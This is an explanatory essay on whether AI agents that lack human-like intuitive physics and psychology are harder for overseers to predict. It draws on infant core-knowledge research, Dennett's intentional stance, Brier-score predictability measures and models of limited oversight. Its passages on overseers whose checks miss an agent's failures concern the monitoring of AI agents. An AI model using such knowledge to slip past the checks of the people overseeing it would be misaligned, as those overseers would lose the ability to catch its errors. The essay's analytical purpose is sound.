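# Whether gaps in intuitive physics and psychology make AI agents' real-world behavior less predictable

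## Core knowledge, AI agents and what it means to predict behavior

Intuitive physics is people's everyday expectations about objects, such as that a cup still exists inside a closed cupboard and that a ball will not roll through a wall. Intuitive psychology is their expectations about agents, or beings that act for themselves, such as that agents pursue goals based on what they see and believe. Infants show signs of many of these expectations in their first year, and adults keep using them, mostly without noticing. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out long tasks in software and in the physical world, and the people who supervise them have to predict what they will do. How far these systems have similar expectations, and whether lacking them makes their behavior harder to predict, are empirical questions.

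Anna and Ben share a flat. Anna leaves her keys in a kitchen drawer and goes out to the garden, and while she is outside, Ben moves them to a hook in the hall. When she comes back for them, Ben predicts that she will open the drawer, so he tells her the keys are on the hook. His prediction relies on assumptions about objects. He assumes that the keys did not vanish when Anna shut the drawer, could not sink through the wood, and would still be there if nobody had touched them. He also assumes that Anna wants the keys, will take a short route to them, and will look where she last saw them, because she did not see him move them. Finally, he assumes that Anna shares his assumptions about objects. If she thought that keys might dissolve in closed drawers, he would have no idea where she would look. Ben has never asked Anna whether she shares these assumptions, and he would have made the same prediction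 about a stranger.

### Core knowledge of objects and agents

The term core knowledge comes from Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard University. *What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2022) argues that infants learn fast because they start with at least six cognitive systems, each of which handles one kind of thing. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) lists the six as places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. An earlier paper, *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007), described four systems, for objects, agents, number and geometry, and a possible fifth for social partners.

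Spelke places core systems between perception and belief. Like perception, they work from birth, automatically and without awareness. But they represent things that nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched, or what another person is trying to do. Adults keep these systems, and everything they learn later builds on them, which is why Spelke calls core knowledge "our species' most basic common ground". She adds that people are rarely aware of it. Ben does not know he assumes that keys still exist when he can't see them, so he would be unlikely to think of checking whether a household robot's behavior fits the same assumption.

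The cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum have proposed that the object system may work like a physics engine, the part of a video game's code that moves things around, and Spelke finds this proposal useful. The engine keeps a rough three-dimensional inventory of objects, with each one's size, coarse shape, mass, position and motion. At every time step, it uses approximate Newtonian mechanics to calculate where everything will be next. A model like this can predict where a ball will emerge from behind a screen. It can also be run in reverse to estimate properties such as weight, by searching for the hidden arrangement that best explains what is visible. The system for agents may do something similar by simulating a person who acts efficiently to get something of value.

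The object principles in the table come from *Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994), though Spelke counted solidity as part of continuity. The agent principles follow *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016), a review of two decades of infant research.

| Principle | Expectation | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | A moving object stays in one piece and keeps its boundaries | Lift a mug by the handle and the whole mug comes up, without the table |
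| Continuity | An object follows one connected path and never skips a stretch of it | A train that enters a tunnel travels through it before coming out |
| Solidity | Two objects cannot fill the same space at the same time | A ball that rolls up to a wall stops there |
| Contact | Objects affect one another's motion if and only if they touch | A parked shopping cart stays put until something bumps it |
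| Goals | An agent acts for an end and sticks to it | A child who always picks the pear over the apple reaches for the pear after the two swap places |
| Efficiency | An agent spends as little effort as the situation allows | A walker who used to go around a fence walks straight across once the fence has gone |
| Perception | An agent acts on what it can see | A driver does not brake for a cyclist whom a parked van hides |
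| Belief | An agent acts on what it takes to be true, even if it is false | Anna heads for the drawer |

Object permanence, the expectation that things continue to exist out of view, follows from continuity. The contact principle applies only to objects, since one person can make another move by calling across a room. The agent principles can also conflict, and infants seem to rank them. Baillargeon and colleagues report that infants expect an agent to choose the object it prefers even when another is somewhat easier to reach.

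The 1994 list leaves out gravity and inertia, although babies see things fall every day. Spelke's explanation was that early knowledge captures what is most reliable about objects and omits much of what is most obvious. Objects of everyday size never move discontinuously, but they do sometimes stay up without visible support.

An understanding of belief is less firmly established than the rest of core knowledge. Spelke describes infants as viewing actions as intentional, goal-directed, efficient, causal and guided by perception, but she thinks young children learn concepts of mental states. Baillargeon and colleagues think infants understand false beliefs as well. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the experiment that started the debate. A toy moved while an actor was away, and 15-month-olds looked longer when she searched for it in its real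 location than when she searched where she had left it. Some researchers accept this result but think something weaker than a concept of belief explains it. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states theory of mind.

The rival view is that infants learn all of this. Jean Piaget, whose stage theory dominated the field for much of the twentieth century, held that young infants cannot represent hidden things at all and learn that objects persist by acting on them. Part of his evidence was that babies under eight or nine months typically do not search for something they have just watched an adult hide (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024, *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*). More recent critics propose other ways of learning, and one suggests that some of the learning happens in the womb. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, offers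 definitions that both camps could test. A cognitive system is innate if it already works on the infant's first informative encounters with the things it applies to, and learned if such encounters shape it. If ordinary experience is enough to teach a baby that objects persist, enough video might teach an AI system the same thing. A strong innate component would instead give engineers some reason to build the expectation in.

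Much of the evidence on both sides comes from the violation-of-expectation method. An experimenter shows an infant two similar events, one possible and one that breaks a principle, and measures how long the infant looks at each. In the classic version, which Margoni and colleagues describe, infants of five and a half months first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In the possible event the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box, and in the impossible one it swung the full 180 degrees. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that motion, and the difference disappeared when the box was out of the way. Controls like this one matter because infants also look longer at things that are new to them. Adults call such events surprising, but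 Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, describe the processes behind infants' longer looking as "hotly debated". Researchers can run the same comparison on a machine that predicts video, using prediction error instead of looking time. The surprise score is the error on the impossible video minus the error on the matching possible one.

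### Models, agents and harnesses

The appropriate test depends on the kind of AI system. A language model learns from huge quantities of text to continue a text, which also lets it answer questions. A multimodal model is a language model that also accepts images or video. Experimenters can show it a clip of a ball passing through a wall and ask whether the event is possible. A video prediction model learns to fill in missing or future parts of a video, either as pixels or as a compressed internal summary of the scene. It may not produce words, so experimenters instead measure how far its predictions are from what the video actually shows.

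An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists modifying code, managing databases and running complex workflows as typical jobs. A robot that moves through a building is also an agent. Its model usually produces only outputs such as text, so it needs other software, called the harness, to turn them into actions. The harness gives the model the goal, any stored notes and an observation, such as the contents of a file or a camera frame. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out, and the result becomes the next observation. This loop repeats until the task ends or someone stops it.

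Because of this division of labor, a strange action is not always caused by a gap in the model. Suppose an agent puts a tool in a cabinet and, twenty steps later, starts looking for a replacement. The model may not expect hidden objects to persist. Or the harness may have dropped the note that recorded where the tool went, and the same model with better storage would open the cabinet. An overseer, the person responsible for deciding what an agent may do and noticing when it goes wrong, sees the same behavior in both cases.

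### Three senses of predictability

People who call an agent unpredictable may mean any of three things. The agent may act differently when given the same task twice, its overseer may be unable to anticipate its behavior, or even a statistical tool given records of past behavior may be unable to forecast what the agent will do.

Rabanser and colleagues measure sameness across runs, which they call consistency. An evaluator gives the agent each task several times and notes the share of runs, p, in which it succeeds. The task's score is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, an agent that always fails also scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Success in eight runs out of ten gives 0.36, a low figure for what sounds like a decent record. A separate set of measures compares the actions along the way, since an agent can reach the same result by different routes,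 and that makes its work harder to audit. (Rabanser and colleagues keep the word "predictability" for something narrower, namely whether the confidence an agent states matches how often it succeeds. An overseer can treat that stated confidence as one more forecast.)

A common measure of how well a person or a tool predicts behavior is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses scores of this kind to define unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any forecaster from a given family can reach within a given budget. An agent's predictability therefore depends on who is forecasting, what information they have and how much effort they make. Six imaginary self-driving cars illustrate this. All have the same average performance, 62.5 percent,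 but car A's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is and car B's on how thick the fog is, while the results of cars E and F show no simple pattern in either. A passenger who knows only the average cannot tell the cars apart. Chance also limits how accurate any forecaster can be. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the best forecast is 0.7 on every toss, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.21.

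A hypothetical delivery robot shows how behavior can be predictable in some senses but not others. The robot must pass through 100 hospital doorways, and it stalls at any doorway with a shiny metal strip across the floor. The strips lie in 25 doorways, all of them wide main entrances, and the other 75 are narrow. The robot stalls at the same 25 on every run, so its consistency score is a perfect 1. A tool with a record of the floor fittings can forecast every doorway correctly, for a Brier score of 0. A nurse who has never heard about the strips might use common sense and judge the robot like a person pushing a cart, expecting wide doors to be easier than narrow ones. If the nurse gives the robot a 90 percent chance at the wide doorways and 60 percent at the narrow ones, the Brier score is 0.32. That is worse than the 0.19 scored by someone who knows only the average success rate and forecasts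 75 percent every time.

A person can also predict the robot better than the tool does. On the robot's first day in a new building, the tool has no records for that floor, while a nurse who sees a freshly mopped corridor may well expect a skid. If the robot's fault were instead a loose sensor that stopped it at random in one doorway out of ten, its consistency would drop to 0.64, and neither the nurse nor the tool could score below 0.09, however much information they had about the building.

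None of these scores measures competence. A robot with a dead battery won't pass through any doorways, and anyone who knows about the battery can predict that perfectly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point formally by assigning zero unpredictability both to a system that always produces the worst possible outcome and to one that always produces the best. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because "failing could be predictable".

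The two properties can point to different choices. The robot with the loose sensor gets through 90 doorways on average, and the robot that stalls at strips gets through only 75. Yet a hospital might sensibly prefer the second robot, because staff could send it along routes without strips and it would arrive every time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's validity envelope as the conditions under which one can forecast acceptable performance, and argues that knowing the envelope can make a fragile system useful. But staff would first have to find out about the strips, since a nurse who planned the route by intuition would send the robot through the main entrances.

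## The argument that missing common sense makes agents unpredictable

The nurse forecast the delivery robot badly by judging it like a person with a cart. One possible explanation for such mistakes is that people predict each other using expectations they all share, and that some AI agents do not have those expectations. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Overseers predict what an agent will do by attributing goals and beliefs to it, and by assuming that it expects objects and people to behave in the usual ways.
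2. Some agents lack some of these expectations.
3. When a missing expectation matters to the task, the agent does something its overseer does not foresee.
4. Such agents are therefore harder for overseers to predict than agents that have the expectations.

Suppose someone shuts a ladle in a drawer in full view of a kitchen robot's camera, then asks the robot to serve the soup. Its overseer expects it to open the drawer. If the robot loses track of objects once they are hidden, it may instead tip the pot over the bowls, which nobody will have thought to forbid.

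### Predicting machines by giving them beliefs

The idea that people predict machines by attributing goals and beliefs to them owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) starts with a chess computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. The opponent could take the physical stance and trace the flow of energy through the machine, or take the design stance and work through its program, assuming that every part does its job. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in either way. That left the intentional stance, in which the opponent treats the computer as if it wanted to win and knew where the pieces were, and asks which move would be most rational. Dennett thought that whether the computer really has beliefs makes no difference to the prediction. An overseer of a modern agent is in much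 the same position as the chess player, since nobody can work out the agent's next action by reading the billions of numbers in its model.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the method as a series of steps. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume the system knows every truth that matters to it and that its experience has made available. For example, few people would believe someone who watched a gun being loaded and then claimed not to know it was loaded.

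An overseer who applies this rule to the kitchen robot relies on an assumption about hidden objects. The robot's camera recorded the ladle going into the drawer, but the robot can infer from this that the ladle is *still* there only if its model keeps track of things out of view. The overseer will probably assume that it does, as a human mind would.

Dennett thought the intentional stance could work with very little common ground. An observer on a distant planet could predict creatures with no human feelings or outlook by working out what they need and assuming that natural selection has made them good at getting it. For an AI agent, training takes the place of natural selection, but it justifies confidence only in situations similar enough to those in training. Dennett also warned that the stance's predictions fail where the design is flawed, and that nobody can foresee these failures using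 the stance alone. A robot that loses track of hidden objects has this kind of flaw.

### From learning speed to predictability

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) made an influential case that AI systems lack these expectations. They called intuitive physics and intuitive psychology "start-up software", abilities that children have well before they try to learn something like a video game. They took no position on whether these abilities are innate, and focused on how quickly people learn and how flexibly they use what they have learned. In the video game Frostbite, people did better after a few minutes of play than neural networks did after almost a thousand hours.

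Lake and colleagues also suggested practical uses. A robot in a cluttered garage needs intuitive physics to judge which pile of tools is stable, and a self-driving car could use intuitive psychology to judge whether a pedestrian is paying attention or chasing a ball. In both examples the machine makes the predictions. Lake and colleagues did not argue that people would find such machines easier to predict, and they called it perfectly reasonable to build AI without imitating human cognition.

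"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" gives a reason to expect surprises from systems without "start-up software", its term for the intuitive physics and psychology that people develop early in life. If one figure is heading for a box and a second gets in its way, infants and adults are likely to see the second as hindering the first. A neural network could reach the same judgment with a simple cue, that blocking someone's path is bad. But if the box holds something harmful and the first figure doesn't know it, people see the blocker as protective, while a network relying on the cue would still judge the blocking as bad. An overseer who had only seen the network agree with people in ordinary scenes would have had no warning of this disagreement.

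Later work made the connection to predictability more direct. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing AI systems as "thought partners" that understand their users, act in ways users can understand, and share users' picture of the world or the task. The paper does not test whether a shared picture makes a system easier to predict.

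Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) make a fuller version of the argument in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. The title refers to mental abilities that shape human behavior but are hard to infer from it, and so are scarce in the data that companies train models on. These include monitoring one's own work, changing strategy when something fails, and social and common-sense reasoning, which covers both intuitive physics and working out what one person thinks another person thinks. Mineault et al. argue that because AI systems lack these abilities, people's intuitions about how a system's behavior will carry over from one task to the next are "dramatically off the mark". They conclude that the type of failure matters as well as the rate. When two systems fail equally often, people can work more easily with the one whose failures they can notice, interpret and anticipate.

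Mineault and colleagues' main example is a chess program. They asked three leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) to build a web page for practicing three endgames that a player can win in one move, and ran the request ten times on each model. None of the models did so reliably. They could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but then set up impossible positions on it, such as one where it is White's turn and Black is already in check. The researchers point out that a novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least make sure that the endgames worked.

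Newer models have replaced all three, and Mineault and colleagues conceded that this particular fault might soon disappear. The example is also weak evidence about intuitive physics and psychology, because they trace the failure to poor self-monitoring. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had already loaded software that could check the positions, yet it stuck with its failing approach even after feedback. An agent could expect objects to persist and people to have goals and still not check its work. Mineault and colleagues also did not ask anyone to predict what the models would do, and they cite an earlier experiment for the claim that people predict badly.

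### Reliability that users cannot see

An agent's failures can also surprise people for reasons unrelated to common sense. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) treats uneven performance as an information problem. Users may know how good a system is on average, but they need to know how good it is at their specific task.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies randomly along the line, following a Brownian motion. The system has the correct answer at randomly scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between them. For a task at distance *a* from the nearest known point on the left and *b* from the nearest on the right, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). If these two points are 8 units apart, the error is 2 halfway between them, about 0.9 at one unit from either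 point, and zero at the points themselves.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose half of the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80 percent of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A walker who can tolerate 6 meters should stay off the bridge, even though the average of 5 looks safe. When the known points are placed completely at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

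Scaling up a system adds pylons. Doubling their number would cut the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker would still spend 80 percent of the way on the long ones. The errors get smaller but no easier to locate. A user who can see the pylons is much better off, because they can rely on the system over short spans and do without it over long ones. Even a system too unreliable to use blindly is then worth having. Users can also learn from experience where the pylons are, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

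Users in this model start with no idea where the long spans are. Real overseers have expectations about where an agent will fail, based on what people find easy and hard, though the nurse would have been better off with no expectations about doorways.

### When a more capable agent is harder to predict

An overseer's sense of which tasks are hard can match one agent's performance but not another's. In a made-up example, two agents face tasks of which 80 percent are easy for people and 20 percent are hard. The overseer forecasts a 95 percent chance of success on easy tasks and 50 percent on hard ones. Agent A succeeds at exactly those rates, while agent B succeeds on 90 percent of easy tasks and 95 percent of hard ones.

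For a group of tasks where the agent succeeds at rate *p* and the overseer forecasts *f*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is due to chance, and the second is due to the overseer's error in estimating the rate.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 86% | 91% |
| Brier score of the overseer's forecasts | 0.088 | 0.124 |
| Brier score if the overseer forecasts the overall rate every time | 0.1204 | 0.0819 |
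| Brier score once the overseer knows both of the agent's rates | 0.088 | 0.0815 |

Agent B is more capable than Agent A but harder to predict. Nearly all of the avoidable error comes from the hard tasks, where the overseer expects B to fail half the time and it almost always succeeds. A sense of what people find hard is very useful for predicting A, but it makes forecasts for B worse than forecasting 0.91 every time. B is harder to predict only because the overseer does not know its pattern. Once the overseer has learned B's two success rates, the score falls to 0.0815, which is better than A's.

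The Brier score counts unexpected successes the same as unexpected failures, which hides a problem for an overseer with limited time. Suppose each agent does 1,000 tasks and the overseer checks only the 200 hard ones. A fails 140 times, and the checks catch 100 of those failures and miss 40. B fails only 90 times, but the checks catch 10 and miss 80. Learning B's failure rates doesn't fully solve this, because the overseer then knows that one easy task in ten will fail but not which one. Spending the 200 checks on randomly chosen easy tasks would catch only about 20 failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance because trust, control and safety depend on it. In this example, the overseer might well choose A even though it fails more often.

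All these figures would be the same whatever caused B's pattern, so a poor Brier score alone cannot show that an agent lacks some part of intuitive physics or psychology.

### What past behavior reveals about new situations

The overseer's knowledge of B is useful only while the tasks stay similar. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment from its behavior in a familiar one. The paper's assumptions favor the observer. The agent acts as if it had a causal world model, a set of mechanisms that determine what follows from each action, and it always picks the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The model is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every action in the familiar environment. The observer can see the agent's circumstances,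 its actions and the resulting utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, but not the model.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A hospital is considering using it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone to the same blood pressure. Two fifths of the AI's earlier patients already had that blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, so this group adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to treatment 1's lead across all patients. Nobody has seen how the other three fifths respond at that blood pressure. According to the AI's model, treatment 1 might work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, or the other way around, so this group could move the lead by 0.6 in either direction. The AI's preference for treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Because that range includes zero, the observer cannot say which treatment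 the AI will choose.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one; the medical AI is neither. Watching an agent in several environments narrows the range, while weaker assumptions widen it. If the AI's model may be slightly wrong about the familiar environment, the lower limit in one version of the example drops from −0.4 to −0.55. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the range runs from −1 to 1, and the observer can't rule anything out, however much past behavior they have seen.

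Knowing which things influence which in the agent's model also narrows the range, and shared intuitive physics could give an overseer some of that knowledge in advance. An overseer who assumes that a robot's model contains solid, lasting objects can rule out some actions in a building the robot has never entered, but if the assumption is wrong, the robot may well do something the overseer ruled out. Bellot and colleagues do not connect their result to common sense, and their theorems describe idealized agents. But the result supports the claim that a mistaken assumption about an agent's model can lead to confident, wrong predictions.

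### Three objections

A missing expectation may cause errors so regular that overseers learn to expect them, as hospital staff could with the metal strips. According to Dennett, people already do this with each other. They start by assuming someone is rational and adjust when predictions fail. In extreme cases they give up on the intentional stance and predict from the pattern of past responses. Users may expect the same with AI. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what it means to feel able to predict an AI system, and one answered that the system would become more and more predictable with experience.

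That is a good reply where errors are frequent, minor and stable. But an overseer may see a rare, serious error only once, and an update to the model may change the pattern of errors. People can also draw the wrong lesson from an error. Dennett notes that when a prediction fails, people first assume that the other party lacked some information or wanted something else. An overseer who sees the robot tip the pot may therefore clean its camera lens, having concluded that the camera missed the ladle going into the drawer.

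Another objection is that an agent could share every human expectation and still be unpredictable because it is better than people at the task. A chess player who cannot find the best move cannot predict that the computer will play it, and giving the computer core knowledge would not help. The intentional stance can still narrow the options, since Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering.

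The stance also works better for broad predictions than for exact ones. Someone who overhears half of a phone call about bringing the boss home to dinner and picking up some wine can predict that two people and a bottle will arrive by car within the hour, without knowing about the traffic. Overseers often need only broad predictions, such as whether an agent will stay within its budget. But even these can fail when the agent lacks common-sense expectations. An overseer can expect a very skilled robot to use a ladle without knowing how it will find one, but can't expect the same of a robot that loses track of hidden objects.

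Finally, predictors may not need to share an agent's intuitions. Dennett imagines Martians who forecast the stock market by tracking particles, without attributing beliefs to anyone. A more practical option is to forecast agents statistically from their records, and Mineault and colleagues report a regularity that could help. They measure a task's length by how long it takes people. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time has stayed at about a fifth of the length it completes half the time, even as the latter grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. A model that completes half of all 10-hour tasks should therefore complete about 80 percent of 2-hour tasks, even if its individual mistakes are strange.

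Missing expectations matter less for oversight if statistical forecasts are good enough. But an overseer can't tell from a failure rate what the agent will do when it fails. In new environments, the limits that Bellot and colleagues derived apply as much to a statistical tool that has only behavioral data as they do to a person.

### What evidence each premise would need

An experimenter could test whether overseers rely on the assumption that a robot shares their intuitive physics by telling half of a group of forecasters that the robot loses track of hidden objects. If this changes their forecasts only for scenes with hidden objects, then forecasters who aren't told are relying on the assumption that the robot has object permanence.

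To show that an agent lacks an expectation, testers would need tests that it cannot pass by a shortcut, meaning a surface feature that lets it get the answer without the relevant knowledge. They would have to examine both the model and the whole agent, including its harness. They would also have to name the version they tested, since the next one may behave differently.

The link between a missing expectation and a surprised overseer is the hardest to establish. The clearest evidence would come from having the same people forecast the behavior of two agents with similar success rates, only one of which has the expectation. Success rates need to be similar because the chance part of the Brier score, *p*(1 − *p*), changes with competence. If the missing expectation causes the extra forecasting errors, they should appear when the ladle is in the drawer but not when it is on the counter. The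 forecasters would also have to work with both agents long enough to show whether the extra errors fade with practice, and whether they come back when the robot moves to a different kitchen.

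## What experiments with infants establish

Researchers who test AI models for these expectations often borrow their tests from infant research. A model's failure on such a test means little unless people have the expectation and the original experiment measured it. The infant evidence is good for some expectations and surprisingly limited for others.

### Objects that persist and block each other

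In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published the rotating-screen experiment, in which infants aged five and a half months saw a screen seem to swing straight through a box. Margoni and colleagues, a group that includes Baillargeon, report that later work found the same effect at four and a half months. At three and a half months, it appeared only in infants who had quickly lost interest in the moving screen beforehand.

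Spelke and three colleagues tested infants' understanding of solidity in 1992. A ball rolled behind a screen toward a wall. As Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe it, the screen then rose to show the ball resting either on the near side of the wall or, impossibly, on the far side. Infants looked longer when the ball was on the far side. The youngest to notice a violation of this kind were two and a half months old.

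In 1995 Spelke and another team tested whether infants expect objects to move continuously. Four-month-olds watched an object go behind one screen and an identical one come out from behind a second screen, with nothing crossing the gap between the screens. When the screens were removed, these infants looked longer at a single object than infants who had seen an object cross the gap did. The first group seems to have inferred that one object could not have moved between the screens without appearing in the gap.

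### Goals, beliefs and helping

Many tests of whether infants understand goals follow a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward. Infants of six and nine months watched a hand reach several times for one of two toys. The toys then swapped places, and the hand reached either along its old path to the other toy or along a new path to the same toy. Infants looked longer when it reached for the other toy, which suggests they thought the hand was trying to get a particular toy, not just moving in a particular direction. In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues had shown 12-month-olds an animated circle that jumped over a barrier to join a larger one. With the barrier gone, infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump than when it went straight across.

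Kristine Onishi and Baillargeon started the debate over false belief with a 2005 experiment on 15-month-olds. An actor hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and later reached into that box twice. The toy then slid by itself into a yellow box. For some infants the actor watched this through a window, and for others she was away. Infants looked longer if she reached into the green box after watching the toy move, or into the yellow box after missing it. A preference for one box could not produce both results.

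The best-known study of helping measured infants' preferences rather than their expectations. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character with eyes as it tried to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down, and an experimenter then offered the infant both of these. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. But a baby could prefer helpers without expecting anyone to help. In fact, Margoni and colleagues report that infants look equally long whether a character helps, ignores or hinders a stranger.

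Older infants form narrow expectations about helping. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* found that infants of 14 to 15 months expected a helper to go on helping the same character. When a new character needed help, 52 infants looked about as long when the former helper stepped in (19.6 seconds on average) as when the former hinderer did (19.4 seconds). They seem to have learned who cares about whom rather than who is generally kind.

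### Whether longer looking means surprise

Infants look longer at new things, so critics suspect that these experiments measure a preference for novelty. In Woodward's study, for example, the hand reached for a new toy. Infants can also prefer familiar things, because they often go back to something they have not finished taking in. In a 1982 experiment, infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object to a new one after studying it for 10 seconds, but preferred the new one after 30 seconds. In the rotating-screen experiment, the impossible swing was also the familiar one. Because infants can prefer either new or familiar things, critics can explain a result in either direction.

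Defenders reply with control conditions that keep the visible change but remove the violation, such as rotating the screen with no box in its path. Infants attended equally to Woodward's hand reaching for either toy if the second toy had been missing at first, or if a screen had hidden it from the actor. In both cases the actor could see only one toy, so reaching for it revealed no preference, even though the later switch looked just as new. The circle's jump drew no extra attention if there had never been a barrier in its way.

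Another kind of control gives infants an explanation for an event that would otherwise seem impossible. Infants of five and a half months saw a tall toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a high window in it, without appearing in the window. They looked longer at this than at a short rabbit that would have passed below the window. But if an experimenter had first shown them two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, they looked equally at both events. With two rabbits, one could stop behind the screen and the other could emerge, so neither had to pass the window. A rival account held that infants look only at the part of the screen level with the rabbit's face, and so noticed the window only when the rabbit was tall. This would require them to overlook a window seven times the size of that face whenever the rabbit was short.

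The psychologist Marshall Haith argued in 1998 that researchers must rule out every perceptual explanation before they credit infants with knowledge. No experiment can do that, because there is always another possible explanation. Margoni and colleagues answer that few of these explanations are plausible. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, agrees with Haith and would abandon the method. Paulus objects that people stare for many reasons besides surprise, and that surprise does not show which piece of knowledge produced it. Paulus also cites a mathematical model by Gregor Schöner and Esther Thelen that reproduces the rotating-screen results using only processes that excite and inhibit attention, with no representation of a hidden box. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend the method, which researchers have used in thousands of studies.

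The best evidence on this dispute comes from pooling experiments. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked about 25 percent longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. The standardized difference (the gap divided by the spread of looking times) was 0.29. If looking times followed a bell curve, a random look at an unexpected event would last longer than a random look at an expected one about 58 percent of the time. Adjusting for unpublished failures lowered the estimate to between 0.17 and 0.23. The effect is real but small, and since the studies averaged 25 infants each, many single experiments could miss it.

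Kunin and colleagues also used the data to test the novelty objection. In every study, infants saw an opening event repeatedly, then an expected event that looked different from it, and an unexpected event. The researchers compared the response to a change in appearance with the additional response to a violation. If infants react only to appearances, whatever strengthens one response should strengthen the other. But infants who tired of the opening event sooner responded more to a change in appearance and no more to a violation. Younger infants responded more strongly to violations, while age made no clear difference to the response to a change in appearance. The two responses therefore seem to come from at least partly separate processes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that novelty explains both.

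This finding raises a doubt about the youngest infants in the rotating-screen work, since only those who lost interest quickly noticed the impossible swing. If how quickly infants lose interest is not generally related to their surprise, that result may be partly due to chance. The 76 studies that Kunin and colleagues analyzed include none of the classic experiments on the screen, the ball or the reaching hand, and most of them concern agents. The analysis found no difference between physics and psychology, but it included few physics studies.

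Other measures of surprise have not settled the matter. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) showed 9- to 10-month-olds four kinds of violation, including violations of solidity and cohesion, and measured their pupils, which should widen in surprise. They found no clear effect (*No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*), but with 21 infants they could easily have missed one as small as the average in the pooled looking data.

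The critics have the better case on false belief. Cecilia Heyes proposed in 2014 that infants in the watermelon study responded to whichever movement differed from the last one they remembered, and that the actor's return made them forget the toy's move. That forgetting seems unlikely, because the actor had appeared in the same way at the start of every earlier reaching trial. But the original interpretation also requires a lot of the infants, who had to understand what an actor in a visor could see through a window and not be distracted by a watermelon slice that moved by itself. Paulus cites a study in which adults watched three scenarios from infant false-belief research and found only one of them plausible.

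### The ManyBabies replications

ManyBabies is a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiments and publish their plans in advance. Its study *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories. The teams tested 1,018 infants and had usable data from 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In 2007, 26 of 28 infants had chosen the helper. This time 49.3 percent did, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.9 percent chose the one that pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance. The study concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or does not exist. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference in slightly older infants, measured by where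 they look rather than what they choose.

The consortium's work on beliefs uses anticipatory looking, which records where a viewer looks before an agent acts. In 2007 Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked toward where a mistaken person would search. A later attempt to repeat this in two laboratories failed, even though some of the original researchers took part. In a 2018 survey of 65 published and unpublished attempts to replicate similar findings, fewer than half fully succeeded.

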